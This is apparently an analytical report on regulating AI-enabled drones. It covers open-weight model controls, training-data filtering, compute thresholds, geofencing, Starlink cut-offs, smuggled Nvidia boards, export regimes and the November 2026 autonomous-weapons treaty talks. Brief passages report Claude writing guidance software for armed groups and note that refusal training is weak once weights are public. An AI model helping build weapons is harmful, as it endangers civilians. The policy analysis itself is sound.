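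Lawmakers have limited power to impose such a delay. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The United States also has little legal power over Moonshot or Alibaba, whose models are among the strongest that anyone can download.

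Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers and programmers spread the methods anyway, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The comparison is a good guide to what happens after a model is released, but a weaker guide to what happens before, because a competent programmer could write encryption software alone, whereas only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model. Governments can at least identify those organisations and negotiate with them, as China does by requiring a security assessment before a company offers a model to the public.

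### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can try to make a model less dangerous before publishing its weights. Training it to refuse requests is weak protection once other people control the file. Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data is more promising, because the model never learns them.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November.

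The filter therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, about a sixth. The filtered model failed 19% of the test, twice as much as the unfiltered one, which could matter in an attack where every step has to work. But even with the filter, anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro got a far better hacking model than the one it replaced. The most likely explanation is that much of hacking is programming and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to improve, and that these skills carried over, although an incomplete filter would produce the same numbers.

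Filtering has worked better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject much better than conventionally protected models did, with no measurable loss of other abilities. They were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

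The well-known filtering projects have dealt with hacking, biology and chemistry, and none has tested the method on weapons engineering. The Kimi result suggests it would work poorly there. A developer could remove missile manuals and papers on warheads, but guidance software depends on control theory, computer vision and navigation, which fill ordinary textbooks. Removing those would ruin the model for robotics and aviation. The people who most need the help may also be able to do without the military material, since Anthropic says the customers in its weapons cases already understood their hardware. Filtering might still prevent a model from helping with warheads and fuzes, which have the fewest civilian uses.

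### Whether large models are the right target

Most of these controls apply to large language models, but the model that steers a drone is usually a small vision model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, January 2026), by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that American policy had confused the two. The title refers to the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it.

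Gupta and Reddie trace officials' interest in computing partly to research showing that language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing. Officials also favoured computing because inspectors can count chips in ports and data centres. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI named biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers, but it identified the models it covered by their size and by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In their account, policymakers gradually came to treat this stand-in for danger as the thing to control.

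They give two reasons why the approach fails. The first is that small systems can be weapons. Ukraine's army uses models with a few million weights, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These models run on computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as the data-centre chips that export rules restrict. Researchers in China produced images for training a small model to identify radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Chinese companies have also trained strong language models on chips that complied with export rules.

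The second reason is political. No administration defined the harm its thresholds were meant to prevent, so nobody had to show that the harm had gone away before relaxing them. Commerce dropped the 2025 rule, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy, and in December 2025 the government allowed sales of advanced chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie add that the thresholds favour large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than small laboratories.

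The first argument is very strong for the software aboard a drone. Training a small vision model takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold, so even a large error in this estimate would not bring the model near it. A government that lowered the threshold far enough to cover such models would have to regulate university coursework, traffic counters and crop surveys. It would also be too late, because such models are already public and many people know how to train them.

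The best argument for restricting access to large models is that they now do the engineering work, as Claude did for the cell in Yemen and the Russian swarm team. Without the strongest hosted models, such groups would have to use open-weight ones, which for now write worse guidance software. Gupta and Reddie's examples are mostly of armies, which need this help least because they have their own engineers.

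This reply justifies controls on large models, but not the compute threshold. A model that is strong at one military task can be weak at another, so a single number for training compute would be a poor guide to which model helps with which weapon. Testing what each model can do would be a better guide. Gupta and Reddie's own proposal is similar. They want regular tests for weapons-related abilities that take account of data and algorithms as well as computing, and a definition of weaponisation based on a system's effects.

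Their definition also has problems. It covers deliberate misuse of an AI system and any system with the "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, create an advantage in conflict or materially help with either. A model that counts lorries at a junction could arguably qualify, since the same software could mark lorries for attack. A regulator would have to decide how much adaptation a system could need before its capability no longer counted as "immediate", and software that adapts other software keeps reducing the work adaptation takes.

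Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues for keeping compute thresholds alongside other controls, such as those on access to hosted models, because people are likely to get round any single control. For weapons software, compute thresholds are the least useful of these. Controls on hosted models can slow a group that has not yet written its program, but they depend on keeping the models' weights secure.

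## Controls on firmware, drones and components

Unlike published weights, an armed drone's hardware and some of the services it relies on have makers and sellers whom a government can regulate. Regulation works best at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace. Judging a control therefore requires knowing how many suppliers there are, what a buyer could use instead, how the control burdens ordinary users, and what happened when somebody tried it. The table gives rough answers to the first three questions.

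| Point of control | Who holds it | Substitutes | Cost to civilian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly limits in firmware | Mainly one company, DJI | Other makers' drones, home-built drones | Some blocked lawful flights |
| Open-source autopilots | Nobody | Any of the existing copies | Heavy for universities, farmers and small manufacturers |
| Satellite internet | Mainly SpaceX | Slower satellites, radio relays, cable, autonomy | Registration, and cut-offs by mistake |
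| Onboard AI computers | Nvidia and several smaller rivals | Rivals' boards | Heavy for students and robot makers |
| Fibre-optic cable and drone radios | Mainly Chinese manufacturers | Few at a similar price | Higher prices and delays |
| Explosives and detonators | Armies and licensed companies | Captured munitions, home-made explosives | Paperwork for mines, quarries and farms |

### No-fly limits

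The Chinese company DJI sells about 70% of the world's consumer drones. In 2013, though no law required it, DJI introduced geofencing, in which the drone compares its position with a map of restricted zones. The strictest zones around airports, prisons and government buildings stopped a customer's drone from flying at all.

DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its apps would only warn American pilots about such zones, and would show the aviation regulator's official map instead of its own. It had already made this change in Britain and several European Union countries in January 2024. DJI argued that regulators now publish proper maps and that the operator, not the manufacturer, bears final responsibility for a flight. Paterson and Khalil write that in November 2025 the company announced it would remove the hard limits worldwide. DJI had been the largest company applying the remedy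 that Kreps preferred in 2021.

DJI's reasons make sense for lawful pilots, since the company's map could ground a fire brigade's drone at an airport fire. But a warning is less effective than a block at stopping careless pilots, and geofencing worked best against carelessness. The old system also had gaps. Days before the American change took effect, a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025).

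Geofencing has a weak record against armed users. In early 2017, while Islamic State was bombing Iraqi troops from the air, DJI added large parts of Iraq and Syria to its restricted zones. Nobody has published a measure of the effect, and the group was already building some of its own aircraft. In April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, but both armies kept using its drones in large numbers because volunteers bought them elsewhere. Paterson and Khalil treat geofencing as one of several layers of protection because determined users can get around it.

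In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission put DJI on its list of equipment that poses a security risk, which bars the company's new products from sale in the United States. American officials were mainly worried about Chinese spying. The ban makes lawful work more expensive because American substitutes cost more. EurAsian Times' *Beijing Removes "Geo-Fencing" From DJI Drones In The U.S.* puts the American-made Teal 2 at about $16,000 and a comparable DJI model at about $6,000. Washington also loses some influence over DJI's firmware by shutting the company out of the market.

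### Remote identification

Remote identification works like a number plate. The drone broadcasts an identifier, its own position and the position of its operator or take-off point, and police nearby can read the signal. American regulators began enforcing the requirement in March 2024. It covers drones that owners must register, so hobbyists' drones under 250 grams are exempt. The European Union, Britain and Japan have comparable rules.

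The system helps police find the pilot after a flight but does not prevent the flight, so it works on people who did not mean to break the law or did not expect anyone to look for them. The drone that hit the firefighting aircraft weighed less than 250 grams and may not have been broadcasting. The FBI identified the pilot within weeks by other means, and he agreed to plead guilty.

American military bases provide a harder test. Paterson and Khalil cite about 350 drone intrusions at 100 domestic installations in 2024, most of which would have come after enforcement began. The authorities could not identify the operators despite weeks of investigation. Some were probably hobbyists, and some reports of drones turn out to be aircraft or stars, but an attacker would be at least as hard to identify.

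Remote identification can still help guards indirectly. If nearly every lawful drone near a stadium is broadcasting, one that isn't deserves attention first. But guards need another way to detect the silent drone, such as radar or cameras, and most places have neither.

### Open-source autopilots

A drone built from parts doesn't need DJI's firmware. Many builders instead use an open-source autopilot (a flight-control program). The best known is ArduPilot, which hobbyists began writing nearly twenty years ago and which now runs on survey aircraft, farm drones and university projects.

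The open-source autopilot ArduPilot also flies weapons. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's security service launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones ran ArduPilot and that its original creators were in awe of the attack. The article repeated Ukraine's claim to have destroyed a third of Russia's long-range bombers, but satellite pictures supported a smaller number.

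By contrast, the project's current developers commit in their code of conduct, ArduPilot (2018), not to knowingly support the weaponisation of systems that use the software. The code of conduct also lists modifying the software for weapons as unacceptable. In a thread on the project's forum called *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user complained about pictures of military drones. A developer called such use regrettable and said the team had voted to stay out of it.

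ArduPilot's code of conduct binds only people who take part in the project, and its heaviest penalty is a ban. It can't bind other users, because the software's licence lets anyone run the program for any purpose. Developers can refuse to answer questions from someone who is obviously building a weapon. Such refusals used to matter because adapting an autopilot took help from people who knew it, but coding agents now offer some of that help.

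PX4, the other large open-source autopilot, has no such pledge. The project advertises millions of vehicles across commercial, defence and research uses, and its licence lets companies use the code in closed-source products. The Dronecode Foundation, which hosts the project, has promoted a military version of the protocol that drones and ground stations use to communicate. Fourteen teams built and flew demonstrations with it at one of the foundation's events.

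No government has seriously tried to restrict these programs, and it is hard to see how one could. There is no company to license, and shutting down a server would not remove the copies. A ban on publishing new versions would mostly hurt people who need safety fixes, while an armed group could keep using an old version.

### Starlink's two cut-offs

The American company SpaceX controls access to Starlink, a satellite internet service that offers fast connections through small, portable terminals and has no equal on the battlefield. SpaceX never sold Starlink in Russia, but in 2024 reports emerged that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that had come through third countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By the end of 2025, the Russians were attaching terminals to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front.

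Ukraine and SpaceX responded in steps. By 31 January 2026 they had blocked the signal to terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, a limit that mainly affected drones, according to The Insider. On 2 February the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist that would require every terminal in the country to be registered. SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) dates the blocking to 1 February, probably because it counts the earlier steps.

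The Starlink shutdown immediately forced Russian units to rely on older means of communication for several days, and the Institute for the Study of War saw their strikes on Ukrainian supply routes weaken. *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026), published in The Moscow Times, reported that Ukraine took more territory than it lost in the last two weeks of February, for the first time since 2023. Ukrainian media put the gains at up to 300 square kilometres, though the mapping project DeepState marked the areas as contested. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, said the shutdown was one of several factors in the advance.

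The disruption to Ukrainians was modest. Registration could have gone badly, because only about half of the roughly 200,000 terminals in the country had come through official channels. Serhiy Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser responsible for the matter, said the vast majority of users had registered in time. He had an interest in saying so, but there were no reports of a general collapse.

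The advantage was also temporary. On 9 February, four days after the cut-off, Beskrestnov reported that Russia was sending its troops large numbers of terminals for its own satellites. These are slower and bulkier, and Stupak guessed that Russia would need about three months to put a replacement into wide use. A few months can matter a great deal in a war, but a control on one service doesn't work for much longer than the other side needs to set up a substitute, even an inferior one.

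Eight months later a speed limit affected Ukraine's own drones. Its drone units used Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which SpaceX provides mainly under contracts with the Pentagon. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drones began losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, and then it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026).

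Recorded hits on Russian equipment on the first day were 71% below the previous month's average, according to the open-source project Oko Gora, cited in *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). One day's count is a small sample, and the true fall may have been smaller because analysts count hits largely from drone video, which stops when a drone loses its connection. But a Ukrainian commander said his unit alone had lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

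Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, accused Ukraine of using the civilian service for lethal attacks, but said that Starshield was up to the US government. Western media cited sources who blamed the Trump administration, which was pressing Ukraine to accept a peace deal. President Zelensky said SpaceX had blamed a technical fault, but he did not believe this.

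Accounts also differ on how long the limits lasted. Kuragina writes that they ended on 24 October. On 12 November Zelensky announced that the 161-kilometre limit was back along the entire front, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026). Two soldiers quoted in Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026) spoke as if the October limits had never been lifted, which may have been true in their sector.

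The limits hurt Ukraine's defences as well as its attacks. Ukrainian pilots steer interceptor drones into Russia's jet-powered attack drones, but they lose contact with interceptors that fly faster than 160 kilometres an hour, so the interceptors can't catch their targets. Ukraine's prime minister expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August.

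Within a single year, losing access to one company's network hampered both an army that had obtained it illicitly and an allied army that depended on it. The February whitelist worked because the Ukrainian government wanted it and could tell its own users from the enemy's. Conditions for a whitelist are much worse in a country such as Sudan, where the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, hospitals and aid workers have all used Starlink terminals. When SpaceX threatened to cut off unauthorised users there in 2024, nearly a hundred humanitarian and civil society organisations objected, because unlicensed terminals were often the only connection left.

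### Why autonomy weakens controls on the link

Autonomy weakens service cut-offs and radio detection as well as jamming. All three depend on the drone sending or receiving signals, so they have little to block or detect when onboard software replaces the pilot.

How much effect a control loses depends on how much of the flight the software takes over. A drone flying 40 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour takes 24 minutes, and a pilot needs the link throughout. If terminal guidance handles the last kilometre, the pilot still needs the link for more than 23 minutes, so a satellite cut-off still stops the drone as reliably as before, but a short-range jammer beside the target is much less effective. A fully autonomous drone needs no link, so neither control affects it.

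Terminal guidance therefore makes many of the jammers that protect individual vehicles and buildings less effective, but service cut-offs still work. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, so neither jammers nor cut-offs would have worked against them.

Controls on satellite links also give drone forces a reason to do without them. Kuragina concludes that Ukraine would need years to build its own satellite network, and that its most realistic alternative is a mixture of communication channels and autonomous drones. Fibre-optic cable works best on short flights, so it can't replace satellite links for long-range drones. If a government cut off a long-range drone force, the force's engineers would probably put more money into software that chooses targets, which would make a second cutoff less effective.

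### AI computers in Russian weapons

Drone makers still have to obtain a computer to run the vision model. Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers meant for robots and student projects, have become the usual choice. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives a price of $249 for the one in Russia's V2U attack drone. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) records another in a modified version of the Iranian-designed Shahed, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identifies the same product line in the Lancet-3. According to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026), Ukrainian specialists reported a Jetson in Russia's new Monokhrom cruise missile in August 2026 and took it as a sign that the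 missile might use AI.

The United States and the European Union have restricted the sale of such products to Russia since 2022, and Nvidia stopped selling there directly that March. But the computer in the Monokhrom missile dates from March 2025. The Finnish broadcaster Yle examined Russian customs records and found that at least $108 million in Nvidia products had entered Russia since the invasion, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). More than 300 companies had sold them, from China, Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. Most of these sellers appeared in the records only once, and nearly 80 have been on American or European sanctions lists.

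Much of the difficulty comes from companies that make only one shipment, because sanctions imposed afterward fall on an empty shell. On average, each seller accounted for no more than about $360,000.

Yle's $108 million total covers every kind of Nvidia product, including graphics cards for games, so it doesn't show how many boards went into weapons. But even 1% of it would buy more than 4,300 Jetsons at the list price. The total is also probably too low. TechSpot mentions an Indian pharmaceutical company that sent Russia 998 servers containing Nvidia's data-centre chips in 2024, in shipments worth around $300 million altogether. Yle's total must therefore leave out at least some chips that arrived inside another company's machines.

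None of this proves that sanctions failed, because they were meant to make the parts scarcer and more expensive. There is too little public evidence about what Russian factories pay to say how far the sanctions succeeded. Russia needs parts for mass production, so it has to keep buying them. But an armed group that wanted a hundred boards could buy them once, for about $25,000 at retail prices, in a country that is not under sanctions.

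The remaining option is to restrict the boards for everyone. Nvidia told TechSpot that it sells them to students, developers and start-ups, and that it would cut off any distributor it caught violating export rules. Licensing each sale would burden all those customers and probably send them, along with the armed groups, to rival boards. Several manufacturers, including some in China, make such boards, and the software that recognises vehicles does not need Nvidia's.

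### Tracing parts from the wreckage

Ukraine's military intelligence agency publishes a database of the foreign parts it recovers. In early August 2026 it listed 5,816 components from 202 weapon systems, according to *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (TechRadar, 2026). Jackson, a lawyer, counted 6,377 records in mid-November, nine of them for Nvidia parts (*Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, 2026). Each record describes a type of part in a type of weapon, so nine records could represent nine computers or thousands.

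Tracing starts from a serial number. The manufacturer looks up which distributor bought the part, the distributor looks up its customer, and investigators follow the chain until somebody can't or won't answer. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026) that Ukraine had given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers. He also said that the missiles and drones Russia had fired at Kyiv and its region in six months contained 35,000 foreign components. By his figures there were about 6,360 of these weapons, so each contained five or six such parts on average. Ukrainian specialists identified 35 electronic components in the Monokhrom alone, so the 35,000 is probably a partial count.

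The method has one reported success. In April 2026 Vlasiuk said he was "cautiously optimistic" because chips from the Dutch company NXP no longer appeared in newly examined Shaheds, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Supplies of drone components to Russia being cut off* (2026). By July his office was attributing the disappearance to work with law enforcement and manufacturers. Russia kept flying Shaheds with American, Swiss and Japanese parts inside, so it had presumably found a replacement for the Dutch chips. Parts made in 2025 were still reaching Russia from six countries.

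Tracing components requires wreckage and people who can identify the parts in it. The armies of the Sahel are short of both. Elsewhere, outside investigators have done this work. Conflict Armament Research, the British organisation that studied the Houthis' drones, spent 20 months tracing parts of Islamic State's bombs. In 2016 it named 51 companies in 20 countries, nearly all of which had sold their goods lawfully to other buyers. Its findings gave manufacturers a reason to ask more about their customers and gave governments names of middlemen.

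### China's controls on drone parts

China makes most of the world's small drones and most of the motors, batteries and cameras inside them. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for certain engines, lasers, radios and other drone equipment, and for some complete drones. A year later it revised the list, adding some infrared cameras and dropping a temporary control on certain consumer models. It also forbids the export of any civilian drone, listed or not, when the exporter knows it is for military use.

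In theory, Chinese restrictions on drones and components should be the most effective control, because no other country could supply armed groups at the same price. They seem to have had an effect in Myanmar, where ACLED links the resistance's decline partly to them. An effect is hard to find in Russia. Axe (2026), in *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*, reports that most of Russia's FPV drones now use fibre-optic cable and many of its heavier drones use jam-resistant radios, both supplied by Chinese companies.

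China thus controls the supply of parts and restricts it selectively. It wants influence in Myanmar, where it deals with the army and several rebel groups, and it doesn't want Russia to lose. It may be willing to deny parts to jihadists in the Sahel, since they kidnap Chinese workers. But the parts arrive there in consumer goods through ordinary shops and traders, so exporters in Shenzhen can truthfully say they don't know who will fly the drones.

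The controls also burden the wrong people. Ukrainian workshops and Western manufacturers have had to look for other suppliers of motors and magnets, and farmers have waited longer for spare parts. China's hold on the supply will weaken as other countries build factories. Western governments want that for their own security, but it will leave more suppliers to monitor.

### The missile regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement

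The older international controls date from a time when dangerous aircraft were large. The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, when seven rich democracies agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, which apply common guidelines through their own laws. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. These thresholds were based on the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead and the distance of a strike across a small theatre of war. Members are expected to refuse almost all exports of these systems. A looser category covers other missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres with any payload, and each member decides on those exports case by case.

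| Aircraft | Payload | Range | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Reaper drone | About 1,700 kg | About 1,850 km | Strictest category |
| Iranian Shahed-136 | About 50 kg | Up to about 2,000 km | Looser category |
| FPV drone | A few kg | Usually 10–20 km | Not covered |

The Shahed has several times the range needed to fall under the strictest controls of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but only a tenth of the payload. The regime was never meant to deal with small drones. The FPV drone misses both thresholds by a wide margin, and lowering them enough to cover it would also cover most camera drones. The important suppliers are not members either. Iran, which equipped the Houthis and Hezbollah, is outside the regime, and so is China, although it says it follows similar rules. In 2020 the United States reinterpreted the rules for its own exports so that it could treat drones slower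 than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the looser category, mainly to sell more of them. The regime did slow the spread of ballistic missiles, and it may still make it harder for an armed group to get long-range engines and guidance equipment.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose spyware rules did little against hacking tools, also lists drones, mainly based on how long they can fly beyond the operator's sight. A drone needs an export licence if it can stay up for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if it can also take off and fly in strong gusts. FPV drones usually fly for less than half an hour, so this test usually doesn't cover them. Members, including Russia, must all agree to change the list, so since 2022 the United States and its allies have increasingly written new controls among themselves.

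### Chips that enforce rules

Some researchers want to build enforcement into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that would carry a second, smaller processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This guarantee processor could report what the chip had been doing, or refuse to run work that broke agreed rules. States could then make treaties about AI training without trusting each other's word.

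The main difficulty is convincing every side that the device has no hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that would oversee factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one from a batch of *n* compromised devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for a batch of 1,000 but only about 10% for a batch of 100. The scheme would therefore detect large-scale cheating much better than small-scale.

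The proposal concerns the most powerful chips, and it acknowledges that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing. It suggests that consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt. These exceptions may do no harm for large AI models, but they would also cover a drone's small vision model.

Extending the design to such boards would face other problems. A data-centre chip costs around $30,000, so protection at 5% of the price could cost $1,500, about six times the price of a Jetson. Inspectors can find data centres because they use a great deal of electricity and stay in one place, whereas a drone's board weighs almost nothing, travels to a battlefield and is usually destroyed there. Boards already sold would stay outside the scheme for years. The chip would also need to recognise forbidden uses, which is at least as hard for it as for the filters on a hosted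 model.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is less ambitious. It too applies to advanced chips, and would require those under export control to include a way to verify their location, so that officials could spot smuggling. If such measures work, they could make it harder for a state or a rich organisation to train large models in secret, but they would not have affected the computer in Zaporizhzhia.

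### Explosives and detonators

Explosives remain the strongest physical limit in countries at peace. Most people have no lawful reason to own them, armies and licensed companies hold most of the supply, and police take any theft seriously. Licensing also covers detonators, which set off the main charge. The burden on civilians is familiar and falls mostly on businesses that already keep records, such as mines and quarries.

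Two American plots suggest how much access to explosives matters. Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned in 2011 to fly aircraft carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol, obtained a large remote-controlled aircraft. A man arrested in Tennessee in November 2024 had a drone ready to attack an electricity substation. Both had sought explosives from people who were working for the FBI. Autonomous software would not have helped either man get explosives.

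Some people still obtain or make explosives. In November 2025 Queensland police arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material and a drone-mounted bomb, according to Paterson and Khalil. The man who killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester in 2017 made his bomb at home. To reduce such cases, the European Union restricts the sale of certain chemicals to the public, and since February 2021 it has required shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. The rule costs little because it covers few products and sellers have to report suspicious purchases but not investigate them.

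In a war, the limit on access to munitions nearly disappears. Myanmar's resistance fitted mortar bombs to drones, and Islamic State ran its own munitions factories. Conflict Armament Research found that detonators in Islamic State's supply chain had left India under government licences for buyers in Lebanon and Turkey. The licensing worked as designed until the detonators left India, and they were diverted afterwards. Checking where shipments end up and guarding army depots better would help countries like Iraq more than another rule for manufacturers.

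### Watching purchases

Governments could extend the rules for reporting suspicious chemical purchases to cover drones and their parts. Ordinary customers buy one drone or a few spare parts. An order for two hundred identical motors from someone with no business that needs them is unusual enough for a seller to report to the police. Sales would remain legal, and nobody would have to decide whether a part is a weapon.

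Police have already made cases based on drone purchases. In September 2018 Danish police arrested two people suspected of buying drones for Islamic State. Tracking purchases is most useful against groups that need many aircraft, and the invented figures for leaked software suggest that these groups also spend mostly on hardware. A lone attacker buying one drone would not stand out.

Reporting has drawbacks too. Volunteers who supply the Ukrainian army place orders that would look suspicious, as do drone-racing clubs, film companies and agricultural co-operatives. Sellers would need clear guidance so that they didn't simply report customers with foreign-sounding names. The chemicals rule works within one legal system, whereas many drone parts ship directly from Chinese websites to customers. Unless the large online marketplaces co-operated, a reporting rule would cover only local shops.

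### Defending the targets

Defending against drones does not require knowing who built them or where the parts came from, and it does not depend on any single supplier's cooperation. After drones closed Gatwick Airport in 2018, Britain expanded police powers and created restricted zones around sensitive sites. In December 2025 the American Safer Skies Act gave state and local police the authority to protect certain places from drones, which previously only a few federal agencies had.

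The main difficulty in defending against drones is the number of possible targets. Paterson and Khalil note that counter-drone equipment is cheap compared with conventional air defence, but each system covers a small area and needs people to watch it. Airports, bases and power stations can have permanent protection, but even there the record is poor, with at least 57 drone intrusions over two dozen American nuclear sites between 2015 and 2019. Markets, schools and bus stations will mostly have no protection. The European Union's planned "drone wall" of linked detectors had stalled by March 2026, and it was designed for Russian drones, not ones launched from inside Europe.

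Large events are easier to protect because their dates and places are known in advance. In December 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave the 11 American states hosting World Cup matches and the Washington area $250 million for counter-drone equipment. That is about $3.2 million for each of the 78 matches in the United States. Although the equipment remains usable afterwards, spending on that scale makes sense for a World Cup but not for a small local event.

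Peacetime law also limits what defenders can use. Jamming interferes with mobile phones and emergency radios, so Australia, for example, forbids it except in narrow circumstances. Shooting down a drone over a crowd may do as much harm as the drone would have done. As autonomy spreads, jammers will become less useful sooner than radar, cameras, nets and interceptors. Sturdier roofs and earlier warnings would also protect people against ordinary piloted drones, which nearly all attackers still use.

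## Treaties and laws on autonomous weapons

The armed groups, cartels and individuals who might use autonomous weapons sign almost no treaties, but a treaty between states can still affect them indirectly by changing what states build, sell, guard and prosecute.

### A convention that any member can block

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, is a general agreement with five protocols on particular weapons. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

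The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that all the others want. They last restricted a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines, and the protocol they added in 2003 mostly concerns clearing up explosives. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is nearly right. The members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

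### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report of September 2026, which contains the working characterisation of autonomous weapons, listed elements for a possible agreement. Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the report before it was final. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, and predictability and traceability. Even so, 76 states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its members.

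The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was supposed to decide the next step. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed that negotiators finish a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft in 2027. Jurist reported that, during the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

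The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. In September its delegation had told other members that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript). On the conference's first day, Russia held up the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, who attend without a vote, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

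*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate shrank as its supporters tried to win over the two countries.

| When | What the proposal asked for |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiation of a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiation of a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiation of an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" |
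| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaboration of an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will develop it in 2027 and 2028, and members will then decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), but the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome. There was some progress, since the group's previous mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in CCW, 2025). But Russia, the United States or any other member can still block the text, its legal force, or both.

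Even if everything goes well, a treaty will lag behind the spread of these weapons. A protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it. The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force two years and nine months after it was adopted. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031. By comparison, fibre-optic drones reached an armed group within about a year of their first mass use.

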